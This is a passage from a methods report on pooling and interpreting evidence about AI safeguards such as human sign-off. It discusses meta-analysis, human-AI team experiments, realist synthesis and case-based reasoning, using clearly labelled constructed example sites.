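The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty of estimating a spread from only a few sites. With 4 degrees of freedom (k − 2, a common convention), t is 2.78 and the interval runs from 0.08 to 3.8. The formula that Deeks and colleagues now give uses k − 1, which narrows the interval slightly, to between 0.09 and 3.3. Under either formula, sign-off at the new site might prevent nine in ten wrongful decisions or more than triple them. Under the model, the chance that it would do some harm is about one in five.

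The interval from 0.32 to 0.93 estimates the average across sites, and it narrows as researchers add more sites. With sixty sites that varied as much as these six, it would run from 0.46 to 0.65. The prediction interval would still run from 0.15 to 2.0, because knowing the average more precisely doesn't reduce the differences between sites. Collecting more claims at the same six sites would barely change either interval.

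These six results do not establish an average benefit, even though their average is favourable. The usual interval treats τ² as known, although it is estimated from the same six results. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment allows for this, and here it widens the interval to 0.27 to 1.10, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Deeks and colleagues warn that the adjustment can be far too cautious with two or three studies, but Cochrane's software prompts users to apply it when there are more than two and the estimated heterogeneity is above zero.

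The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. Sites A to C have ratios near 0.3 and sites D to F have ratios near 1. The average of 0.54 lies in the gap between them, outside all six sites' intervals. Under the model, more than half of new sites would fall between 0.35 and 0.90, where there are none so far. The model's upper limit of 3.8 is far above anything observed. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals from about five studies upwards, but warn that they can be spuriously wide or narrow when studies are few. The seventh site may well resemble one group or the other, but the manager can't determine which from this calculation.

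### The largest related body of evidence

None of the developer reports or incident records described earlier can be used in this calculation, because none compares rates of harm with and without a safeguard in real use. The closest large body of evidence comes from experiments in which people perform tasks with help from AI. These experiments measure task performance, not harm in deployments, but in many of them a person decides after seeing the AI's recommendation, as in sign-off.

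*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy and error, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive g here means people and AI together did better than the baseline.

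The same team has since built a version that updates itself, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the pooled results. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier analysis.

| Baseline for people and AI together | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
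|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | No figure in the paper |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Two nearly separate sets of studies agree on this, which is good evidence that the pattern holds in experiments. However, heterogeneity is very high, with an I² in AutoAnalysis of 92.9% for the comparison with people alone and 93.8% for the comparison with the better of the two. The average for the second comparison also uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and it shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed.

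Automation adds another source of error. An auditing agent from a different developer checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

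### The comparison that bears on human oversight

An office considering human sign-off already has the AI, so it needs to know how sign-off compares with the AI deciding alone. Neither headline average measures this. One compares people using AI with people alone, which shows how much AI helps people. The other compares the combination with whichever does better alone, which in some experiments is the person rather than the AI.

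*AutoAnalysis* lists the comparison with AI alone as a secondary outcome but gives no estimate for it. The best published figure is the 0.30 from the first analysis, which appears in the supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). For tasks that involve choosing between options, which are closest to claim decisions, the estimate is 0.22 (interval −0.14 to 0.57). The intervals for both estimates include zero, so the experiments don't establish that adding a person to an AI improves performance on average.

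The average also combines opposite effects. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better alone (by g = 0.53, from 249 effect sizes) and raised it where the person was better alone (by g = 2.20, from 121 effect sizes). A simple average of these two figures would have been negative if fewer than about a fifth of the effect sizes, instead of a third, had come from tasks at which people are better. The true effects have an estimated variance of 4.25, or a standard deviation of about 2.1. With this much spread and an I² of 99.3%, the average is almost useless for predicting the effect on any one task. Part of the spread may come from the scale, since g becomes very large when scores within a group hardly vary.

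One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how much the baseline matters. Participants worked with an AI to detect fake hotel reviews and classify birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. The table shows error rates and risk ratios calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Task | Errors, AI alone | Errors, people alone | Errors, both together | Risk ratio against people alone | Risk ratio against AI alone |
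|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 27% | 45% | 31% | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Birds | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

In both tasks, people working with the AI made fewer errors than people alone. Compared with the AI alone, they made nearly two-thirds fewer errors with birds but more errors with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human sign-off should become less useful for routine accuracy as models overtake people at more tasks.

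*Humanwashing* (2026) uses the 2024 average to challenge vague claims that keeping a human "in the loop" guarantees oversight and better performance. The average supports the paper's point that keeping a human in the loop doesn't automatically improve performance. But it doesn't show that an organisation would do better to remove its human reviewers, because the baseline is whichever of the human or the AI performs better alone, which isn't always the AI.

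The experiments also differ from working offices. Participants included doctors, students and online workers, and researchers mostly used their own platforms and materials. The typical study had a single session with about 30 trials and no practice. An official who has signed 200 recommendations that day, and whose manager dislikes delays, may behave differently. Most of the experiments also measured overall accuracy, whereas a safeguard may be meant to catch a few very damaging errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a reason to include people even where AI is more accurate on average.

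### Trying to explain the differences

Meta-regression looks for characteristics that go with larger or smaller effects. Each study's effect size is the outcome, and the study's characteristics are the predictors:

yᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

For the six sites, x might be the number of minutes officials have per claim. Then b₁ is the change in the log risk ratio for each extra minute, u is the real difference between sites that x doesn't explain, and e is chance error. A b₁ of −0.1 would mean that each extra minute multiplies the risk ratio by about 0.90.

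Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and recommend at least ten for every characteristic in the model. With fewer, an irrelevant characteristic can easily match the results by chance. In the constructed example, there are 20 ways to pick three of the six sites, and two of them separate A, B and C from D, E and F. An irrelevant characteristic that happens to be present at three sites therefore has a one in ten chance of appearing to explain everything. If researchers record ten such characteristics, unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one appears to do so is about 65%. Researchers should therefore choose a few characteristics before they see the results.

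More studies reduce the role of chance but don't remove confounding, which occurs when two characteristics appear together and their effects can't be separated. For example, offices that give officials more time may also hire more experienced ones. Randomly assigning participants within every study wouldn't prevent this, because nobody randomly assigned designs to the studies.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. They suspected that people had performed poorly with AI because they never learned when it was wrong. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. Human-AI teams scored 0.12 relative to the better partner alone with such feedback, and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34,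 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. When the AI explained its output, the scores were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

Feedback might explain this difference, but so might anything else that distinguishes those ten papers. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Berger and colleagues added each of the other recorded characteristics to the model one at a time, and the direction of the result held in all 12 versions. That makes some rival explanations less likely, but it can't rule out unrecorded characteristics or combinations of recorded ones. Berger and colleagues describe the finding as correlational and call for experiments. The feedback explanation is still a useful hypothesis for claims offices, where such feedback is often late or missing.

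Findings about explanations show how unstable these results can be. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations and suggested that researchers might pay them less attention. Berger and colleagues found that the result depended on feedback. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). These analyses use different studies or different baselines, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The newest one tested many overlapping characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats the differences as descriptive.

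### Results that never become public

Disclosure selection can distort a meta-analysis too. Suppose that sites D, E and F in the constructed example saw no benefit and never published. The pooled risk ratio from the other three would be 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.37. Q would be 1.4, below the 2 expected by chance, so I² and τ² would both be zero. The missing results would make the evidence look strong and consistent.

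Researchers commonly look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel has a gap. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry with a meta-regression that uses the standard error as the predictor. A coefficient well away from zero means that small studies give systematically different results from large ones. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side, adds mirror images of studies from the other side, and recalculates the average.

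In both the 2024 analysis and *AutoAnalysis*, Egger's test showed that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. It showed no significant asymmetry for gains over the better of people alone and AI alone (p = 0.44 in the 2024 analysis and 0.098 in *AutoAnalysis*). Trim-and-fill added no studies in *AutoAnalysis*, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this can't fully settle the concern. The gain over people alone may therefore be somewhat overstated. Publication bias could cause this pattern, but so could small experiments using tasks or participants for which AI helps more. Whatever the cause, a random-effects analysis makes the distortion worse because it gives small studies relatively more weight.

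These methods would probably work less well on deployment reports. They test for a link between a study's size and its result, but a company may withhold an unfavourable result regardless of how much data supports it. If companies are equally likely to withhold failures from large and small deployments, the funnel plot can look symmetrical while the average is badly wrong. Egger's test can't be run on the constructed example because all six standard errors are the same. Listing deployments before anyone knows their results would give better protection, because reviewers could see which ones were never reported.

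### When pooling is justified

Cochrane requires reviewers to pool studies only if the participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the pooled result to be meaningful. For safeguards, the comparisons and outcomes are probably the hardest to match. One site may compare human sign-off with the AI alone, while another compares it with the old manual process. One site may audit a random sample of decisions, while another counts only decisions overturned on appeal. The resulting risk ratios would measure different things, even though they are on the same scale.

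Bias can also make results differ between deployments. If site A introduced sign-off just as its supplier fixed a faulty model, its ratio of 0.25 would include the effect of the repair as well as any effect of sign-off. Deeks and colleagues point out that a random-effects average is correct only if such biases cancel out, which they consider unlikely.

The strongest defence of pooling is that its main finding can be how results vary, rather than an average. Deeks and colleagues answer the common objection that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by replying that this is a problem for someone interested in apples, but not necessarily for someone with a question about fruit. They also consider it legitimate for a review to study how effects vary with the characteristics of studies instead of producing a single average. In the experiments on people and AI, arguably the most useful result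 for oversight is that effects differed according to whether the person or the AI was better alone, which a single study of one task could not have shown.

This reply is persuasive where there are many comparable studies, and the average can still matter to some people. A regulator who must require sign-off at every site or at none has reason to care about the average, provided that the sites in the analysis resemble those the rule would cover. But Deeks and colleagues warn that quoting an average may mislead when results differ greatly, especially if some point towards harm. For the six constructed sites, it would be better to publish the individual ratios with the prediction interval than to announce that sign-off cuts wrongful decisions by 46%. The pooled data do show that something makes sign-off far more effective at A, B and C. To identify it, researchers need to know how officials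 at each site handled the claims, which risk ratios don't show.

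## What does realist synthesis do with reports that disagree?

Realist synthesis treats disagreement between reports as a clue to the conditions a measure needs to work. Reviewers can use it to explain why sign-off seemed to work at constructed sites A, B and C but not at D, E and F.

The method grew out of *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), a book by the criminologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley. According to *Realist randomised controlled trials* (Bonell and colleagues, 2012), Pawson and Tilley argued that most programmes work for some people under some conditions, and that evaluators should tell policymakers which people and which conditions. *Realist review* (Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2005) extended the approach from evaluating single programmes to reviewing many studies.

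The basic unit of realist synthesis is the *context-mechanism-outcome configuration*, a statement that a measure triggers a particular mechanism in a particular context and so produces a particular outcome. For instance, a training scheme for unemployed people might lead to jobs in a town where employers need the skills it teaches, but not in one where nobody is hiring.

This approach rests on what Pawson and colleagues call a "generative" view of causation. On this view, researchers establishing a cause must understand the process that connects it to its effect and the conditions in which that process operates. On the "successionist" view, which Pawson and colleagues associate with clinical trials, researchers need only switch the cause on and see whether the effect follows.

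### How one measure can work in several ways

An early study of security cameras illustrates this reasoning. In *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, Tilley (1993) examined six English schemes for the Home Office. A camera can't physically stop a thief, so Tilley began by listing nine other ways cameras might reduce car crime, each of which depends on context. For example, arrests would help most where a few thieves commit most of the crimes. Cameras might also attract more drivers, whose presence deters thieves, but this can't help much in a car park that commuters already fill by half past eight.

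The nine mechanisms also imply different patterns in the data, so the schemes could count against some of them. The table covers four.

| Possible mechanism | What one would expect to see | What the schemes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests take thieves out of action | Arrests that come from the cameras | Lewisham: recorded car crimes fell from 24 to 6 with no arrests |
| More drivers use the car park, and their presence deters thieves | A large rise in use | Hull: daytime use rose by 9%, while thefts of cars fell from 27 to 3 |
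| Guards go where the cameras show trouble | Little effect where guards are not on call | Bradford: thefts from cars fell by 68% with no guards conveniently at hand |
| Thieves fear being caught | Less effect when cameras point elsewhere, or once the fear wears off | Wolverhampton and Hartlepool: both patterns appeared |

Lewisham's system had three fixed cameras and a dummy, and its recordings were too blurred to identify a face or a number plate. The cameras led to no arrests, so they can't have reduced crime by removing thieves, a mechanism many people would have assumed.

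In Wolverhampton, one camera covered a leisure centre's car park during the day and turned to the building's roof outside opening hours. Before installation, 17 of the 22 car crimes with a known time happened before 8 pm, compared with 5 of 13 afterwards. A shift at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The pattern also counts against another of Tilley's nine mechanisms, that warning signs remind drivers to lock their cars, because the signs should have worked in the evening too.

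In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did better than those without, but their clear advantage in thefts from cars lasted only nine months. Tilley suggests the effect fades as thieves stop believing that cameras will get them caught. If so, a council might gain more from publicising an occasional conviction than from buying sharper cameras.

The study rules out mechanisms better than it confirms the one that remains. Hartlepool had introduced parking charges six months before the cameras, and Bradford had also repainted its car park and improved the lighting. Tilley concludes that the Hull data can't show how the cameras reduced crime. The Lewisham figures cover only a few months, and there are none for the surrounding area. Most of these problems arose because the schemes had collected their data before anyone had stated the theories to be tested.

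Later researchers did find the framework useful. In *A Review of CCTV Evaluations*, Phillips used it to organise studies from a wider range of sites, and concluded that cameras can deter property crime but that results for personal crime and public order offences are more mixed. That fits a mechanism in which offenders weigh the risk of being caught, since people fighting outside a pub probably consider that risk less than thieves do.

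### From candidate theories to a revised theory

A realist review begins with the theories behind a measure. Pawson and colleagues illustrate this with the publication of hospital ratings. The official theory has four steps: someone rates hospitals accurately, the ratings reach the public, people act on them, and poor hospitals improve. Each step can fail. Hospitals may dispute the data, journalists may distort them, or staff may put their effort into what the ratings measure and neglect the rest. Rival accounts of the third step attribute the pressure on hospitals to regulators, patients choosing other hospitals, institutions that buy care, or shame.

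Reviewers collect such theories from policy documents, practitioners and critics, and then agree with whoever commissioned the review on a shortlist to test. For sign-off at the six constructed sites, the shortlist might contain three:

- Officials compare the recommendation with the claimant's file and catch errors.
- Waiting for a signature delays each decision by a day, which gives missing documents time to arrive.
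- Staff prepare claims more carefully because they know that a named person will sign.

Reviewers next search for evidence that bears on these theories. Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2013), in *RAMESES publication standards*, say that a single search planned in advance is unlikely to be enough, because each revision of a theory raises new questions. Following references from paper to paper often works better than searching databases by keyword. In one review that Pawson and colleagues cite, this method supplied 52% of the empirical studies in the final report, compared with 35% from databases. Reviewers may also look in other fields, since a mechanism can operate in more than one. School league tables can offer lessons about hospital ratings, and research on pharmacists who check prescriptions might offer some about sign-off. The search ends when further documents add nothing to the explanation,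 or when time and money run out.

Reviewers then extract configurations and compare cases. Suppose that the reports from the constructed sites contain the following details.

| Constructed site | Risk ratio | Minutes per claim | Managers' response to rejections | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 20 | Accept them | Read the file and reject errors |
| B | 0.30 | 15 | Accept them | Read the file and reject errors |
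| C | 0.35 | 15 | Accept them | Read the file and reject errors |
| D | 0.90 | 2 | Accept them | Sign without opening the file |
| E | 1.00 | 2 | Question them | Sign without opening the file |
| F | 1.10 | 20 | Question them | Read the file, notice errors and sign anyway |

If sign-off delays decisions by a day at all six sites, the delay can't explain why their results differ. The theory that officials catch errors when they have time to read the file explains the results at sites A to E, but it predicts a benefit at site F, where there is none.

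A realist reviewer goes back to F's report to find out what happened there, rather than just averaging F's ratio with the others. Officials at F had told interviewers that they stopped rejecting claims because managers questioned every rejection. In the revised theory, officials need both time to find errors and managers who let them act on what they find.

Pawson and colleagues recommend stating conclusions in the form "If A, then B". Here the advice might be that sign-off is likely to help if officials have about 15 minutes per claim and managers accept rejections, and unlikely to help if either condition is missing. This advice is far more useful to the manager of a seventh site than a prediction interval from 0.08 to 3.8. However, the manager can't use it to estimate how many wrongful decisions sign-off would prevent. Pawson and colleagues acknowledge that their method will never produce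 effect sizes that apply generally.

### Judging evidence piece by piece

Wong and colleagues ask reviewers to judge each piece of data in a document separately, because one document may contain both a worthless figure and an excellent observation. The two criteria are *relevance*, whether the piece can help to build or test a theory, and *rigour*, whether the method that produced that piece is credible. Reviewers of clinical trials usually grade each study as a whole and set aside the weak ones.

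Imagine that the supplier of the software at constructed site D claims in a brochure that sign-off cut errors by 40%. The brochure gives no denominator or comparison, so a reviewer should ignore that figure. But the brochure also includes a picture of the approval screen, which has a large "approve" button and no link to the claimant's file. The picture is good evidence about context, and the supplier had no obvious reason to fake it.

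Judging in this way often means combining sources that have different weaknesses. To find out whether patients use hospital ratings, Pawson and colleagues would consider a telephone survey, a test of whether people understand the ratings, admissions figures from before and after publication, an experiment that releases ratings to only some citizens, and interviews with patients. If people say in the survey that they consult the ratings, but the test shows that few understand them, the test result is a reason to doubt the survey answers.

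Realist synthesis lets reviewers accept one paragraph of a report and discard the next, so they can also discard whatever contradicts a theory they favour. Pawson and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to write down why they trust or doubt each source, so that readers can challenge their reasoning.

### The closest review of AI safeguards

The closest thing to a realist synthesis of AI safeguards in use is a study of public bodies. For *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) searched one database in March 2024 and found 1,301 documents. They screened the abstracts, read 89 studies in full, and kept 21 that reported empirical evidence on how public organisations put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice. Nine of the 21 come from Scandinavia, and most concern software that supports decisions in areas such as welfare,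 immigration and education.

The team extracted the interventions, contexts, mechanisms and outcomes described in each study, sorted them into types, and linked them into chains. The interventions include staff training and workshops with citizens as well as audits and ethics boards, so they cover more than safeguards.

Audits had different effects in different settings. In one Spanish and one Dutch study, where regulation and organisational capacity were stronger, audits led to what Gagua and colleagues call proactive compliance. Organisations changed their practice in advance, and accountability and fairness improved, though the audits also created extra work or shifted some responsibility to outsiders. In a Finnish study of a fragmented organisation, audits led to symbolic compliance, in which the organisation looked more transparent from outside but nobody became more accountable.

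This contrast is plausible, and it resembles the hypothetical city audit that changes nothing unless the findings reach someone with the power to act. But it is based on four mentions of audits in three studies, and only one of those studies covers the unfavourable setting. The Finnish organisation also differed from the others in many ways besides being fragmented.

Other measures also had mixed results. Training helped some staff interpret the software's output, but in three studies it made staff rely on the software more and weakened oversight. An ethics board for Finland's AuroraAI programme brought several disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data, but its late start limited its influence. Gagua and colleagues conclude that measures tend to last when organisations build them into roles and routines, and to become symbolic when they remain one-off exercises. They also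 found that technical teams often decided what an audit would cover, which left out people who knew the service.

Some of the review's counts are inconsistent. It reports 75 interventions, but the four categories it lists contain 12, 24, 16 and 22, which makes 74. A later passage gives 25 for the second category, which would bring the total to 75. Work on organisational structures and roles "appeared in 13 studies", according to the text, but the accompanying table lists nine. The review also attributes a system that averaged people's incomes to a study of Canada, Poland and Finland, although the description matches Australia's Robodebt scheme, which another of the 21 studies covers. These errors don't overturn the conclusions, but they make it harder to trace a configuration back to its source, which is the main way a reader can check a review of this kind.

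A more serious problem is that the 21 studies rarely stated a mechanism, so the team had to infer most of them. The resulting categories can nearly restate the outcome. If an audit produces paperwork but no accountability, calling the mechanism "symbolic compliance" adds little. A fuller explanation would describe what people did and why. For example, managers may have filed the report and done nothing more because no regulator asked what they had changed.

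Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that it was sometimes unclear whether a passage described a context or a mechanism, that unmeasured factors may explain some patterns, and that they offer plausible explanations without claiming definitive causal relationships. Their outcomes are principles such as transparency, which they coded from the text of the studies. The review therefore can't show that any measure reduced harm, but it offers theories about audits and training that could be tested against new deployment reports.

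### Where context ends and mechanism begins

Context and mechanism are hard to tell apart throughout realist synthesis. If officials distrust the software, for example, their distrust could be part of the context, because it was there before sign-off began, or part of the mechanism, because it makes them open the file.

Leading realist researchers distinguish context from mechanism in different ways. Wong and colleagues write that an intervention alters the context, for example by making new resources available, and that this triggers mechanisms. Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, count both the resources and people's reasoning about them as part of the mechanism. Geoff Wong and Gill Westhorp co-wrote both papers.

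Van Belle and colleagues also warn against the common error of listing a programme's parts as its mechanisms. If the safeguard is that officials must sign, the mechanism is what they think and do because of that requirement.

For deployment reports, a workable rule is to treat whatever was already true before the safeguard arrived as context, and whatever people or systems did in response to it as mechanism. Distrust of the software would then be context, and opening the file would be mechanism. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but two reviewers who follow it will sort the same facts the same way. It also covers safeguards that hardly involve human reasoning, such as a filter that blocks a reply. The filter has a mechanism in this report's sense, although it fits awkwardly with a definition based on how people respond to resources.

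### Explanations that fit any pattern

A determined reviewer can find some difference in context to explain almost any set of results. Bonell and colleagues describe an example from Pawson and Tilley's own book. A trial in Minneapolis found fewer repeat calls for domestic violence when police had arrested the suspect. Later studies in other cities had mixed results, and some showed more repeat violence after arrest. Pawson and Tilley suggested that arrest causes more shame, and so more change, in communities with stronger social norms. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after the results were known, and the cities also differ in many other ways.

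The revised theory for the six constructed sites has the same weakness, because an irrelevant characteristic can separate A, B and C from D, E and F by chance, as in meta-regression. The risk grows if the reviewer also accepts explanations that need two conditions at once, as the revised theory does, because ten characteristics form 45 pairs. Each extra condition makes it easier to revise a failed theory to fit the results.

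Realist reviews are especially exposed to this problem because their questions and theories are supposed to change during the review. Pawson and colleagues strongly advise against publishing a protocol that fixes the question in advance. Wong and colleagues partly address the problem by asking reviewers to report what they originally planned, what they changed and why. Readers can then see that the reviewers added the condition about managers only after site F had contradicted the first version of the theory.

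A better defence is to look for evidence within each case. If a feature of site F were only coincidental, officials there would not normally say that they noticed errors and signed anyway. Tilley similarly used time-of-day data from Wolverhampton to test a specific consequence of deterrence, which could not be tested from a fall in crime alone. The most convincing check would be to predict a seventh site's results in writing before seeing them.

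Pawson and colleagues concede that realist reviews also can't be standardised or reproduced in the way that a Cochrane review can, because so much depends on the reviewers' judgement. They rely on reviewers to explain those judgements, and say that the work takes a lot of experience.

Wong and colleagues' standards, which 37 experts helped to develop, list 19 items that a published realist synthesis should cover. The standards improve reporting, but a team could follow all 19 items and still reach a conclusion that another team would reject. Tools for judging the quality of such reviews are still at an early stage, and *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)* appeared only in 2025. One direct test of agreement would be to give two teams the same deployment reports and compare the configurations they extract. Gagua and colleagues describe collaborative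 review and repeated checks of the sources, but they do not report how often independent coders agreed.

### The dispute over realist trials

Pawson and Tilley thought randomised trials were poorly suited to social programmes, because trials compare outcomes without showing what produced them. Bonell and colleagues agree that researchers should study mechanisms and contexts, but object to giving up the counterfactual. Without a comparison, they argue, a realist evaluation can show at best that an effect is plausible, not how probable it is.

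Their example is a South African programme that combined health education, community projects and small loans to prevent HIV. Observers might find that infections fell in villages where many girls had been leaving school, and conclude that the loans had kept girls in school. But if the programme had chosen villages where infections were unusually high, the rates might have fallen anyway. Similarly, if an office introduces sign-off after its worst month of errors, people might credit sign-off for a drop that would have happened without it.

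Bonell and colleagues also point out that most of the examples in Pawson and Tilley's book do use comparison groups, even if the two don't always acknowledge them. In the car-park study, for example, Hull's fall in thefts is persuasive largely because thefts of cars in the whole city centre fell by only 6% over the same period.

They therefore propose "realist trials", which would test the parts of a programme separately and together, measure the intermediate steps, and repeat the test in different contexts. These trials would combine numbers with interviews and aim to improve a theory as well as to approve a product. To test sign-off, such a trial might randomly assign claims to the AI alone, to officials with two minutes per claim, or to officials with twenty. Computer logs could record whether the officials opened the files.

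Marchal, Westhorp and colleagues, including Pawson, replied in *Realist RCTs of complex interventions* (2013) that a realist RCT was an oxymoron. Van Belle and colleagues later argued in detail against a similar proposal. They argue that a trial treats context and mechanism as separate variables and looks for correlations between them, whereas a realist explanation concerns how the whole configuration of context and mechanism produces an outcome. They add that mechanisms may be impossible to observe directly, and that a trial can test only a few simple configurations at a time because it needs randomisation and control.

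The last point is a real limit, because a three-group trial of sign-off would not have revealed the problem at site F unless someone had already thought of varying how managers respond. But trials can still test a theory once reviewers have one. Van Belle and colleagues themselves accept numerical measures as indicators of a context, mechanism or outcome if a theory specifies what they indicate. If sign-off reduced errors with twenty minutes per claim but not with two, the result would support the theory about time much more strongly than the six constructed reports do, whether or not anyone called the trial realist.

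## How far can one reason from the most similar past case?

A manager who must decide on a safeguard before anyone can run a trial or finish a review can use case-based reasoning, which starts from similar past deployments. Computer scientists began developing the method in the early 1980s for programs that solve problems by recalling specific past cases instead of relying only on general rules.

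### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the procedure as a cycle:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the solution after testing it.
4. Retain whatever may help with future problems, including failures.

In a hypothetical example, separate from the six sites, a housing office uses AI to recommend which applicants should get a flat, and is considering human sign-off. Its staff retrieve the case of a bank where loan officers had 15 minutes to check each AI recommendation and caught most of the errors. They try the same rule for three months and find that housing files take longer to read. They extend the time to 20 minutes and store the episode as a new case.

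The office could also have reused the bank's method instead of its answer. If the bank chose 15 minutes after timing how long its officers took to find errors planted in a sample of files, the housing office could run the same exercise. Aamodt and Plaza call this derivational reuse. It is probably the safer kind of reuse for safeguards, because the same method may work in both offices but give a different number of minutes.

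The revise step depends on feedback. In one early industrial system, a shipbuilder used past cases to choose and fit valves. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the system handled 20,000 irregular problems in about ten months and cut costs by roughly 10% compared with manual procedures. An engineer can usually tell whether a valve fits, but the housing office can't tell as easily whether sign-off works, since a low error rate may only mean that the software rarely makes mistakes. A library of safeguard cases therefore needs to record what each outcome was compared with, or it will recommend measures that happened to be in place when nothing went wrong.

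### Measuring similarity

A stored case usually contains a description of the situation, what someone did about it, and the result. The simplest way to compare two situations is to list their features and count the matches, giving more weight to the features that matter more:

S = Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here m is 1 if the two situations match on a feature and 0 if they don't, and w is the weight of that feature. The next table applies the formula to the hypothetical housing office, which can give staff 15 minutes per case and access to the applicant's file.

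| Feature | Match with another housing office | Match with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Yes | No |
| Type of decision | Yes | No |
| Software supplier | Yes | No |
| Time per case | No (2 minutes) | Yes |
| Access to the file | No | Yes |
| Similarity with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Similarity if the last two features count triple | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Result of sign-off there | Caught few errors | Caught most errors |

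With equal weights, the most similar case is the other housing office, which suggests that sign-off isn't worth the trouble. If time and access count triple, it is the bank, which suggests the opposite. The formula doesn't show which weights are right. Someone who triples the weights on time and access must already believe that sign-off works by letting officials compare the recommendation with the file.

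Yes-or-no matching also treats 14 minutes and 2 minutes as equally different from 15. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, use a measure from psychology in which similarity falls as distance grows:

s = e^(−d)  and  d = √(Σαᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²)

p and q are the two situations' values on each feature, and α is the attention given to that feature. This accounts for differences of degree, but someone still has to choose the α values.

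Aamodt and Plaza distinguish programs that compare surface features from programs that use general knowledge to judge why two cases match. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, was of the second kind. It filed past patients mainly by the internal states that explained their symptoms, and used the symptoms only as a secondary index. A safeguard library could similarly file the failed housing office under "reviewers couldn't see the evidence" instead of "housing". But CASEY relied on a detailed causal model of the heart, and nobody has a comparable model of human oversight.

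Programs can also learn the weights. PATDEX, which diagnosed technical faults, strengthened or weakened the link between a feature and a diagnosis according to whether the diagnosis proved right. Learning weights this way takes many cases with known answers, but safeguard reports are few and often ambiguous.

### Adding up past results or averaging them

Once each past case has a similarity score, a decision-maker has to combine the results. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a formal rule. Each option gets a value based on how it performed in earlier problems:

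U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The sum runs over all remembered cases in which someone chose option a. In each case, q is the past problem, r is its result, u(r) is how good that result was, and s(p, q) is the similarity of the past problem to the present one, p. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest total.

One can instead divide each total by the sum of the similarities, which gives a weighted average. The two rules can give different results, as in this made-up comparison of two safeguards.

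| Constructed safeguard | Past cases | Similarity of each | Result of each | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Summing favours B because B has a longer record, although none of its cases is much like the present one. Averaging favours A, but it would give A the same score if A had only one past case, whose result might have been luck.

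The sum has a serious weakness when applied to deployment reports. A widely sold safeguard collects more reports whatever its merits, and its supplier could raise the total by publishing more successes or splitting one deployment into five reports. The average is harder to inflate this way, but it doesn't correct for unpublished failures.

The sum also depends on where zero lies on the scale of results. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this point the aspiration level, meaning a result that the decision-maker finds neither good nor bad. If it is H, each result counts as u(r) − H:

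| Aspiration level H | Sum for A | Sum for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.3 | A |

Given the same twelve cases, a demanding manager would therefore choose A and an undemanding one would choose B. The averages stay in the same order at every level, because H lowers both by the same amount.

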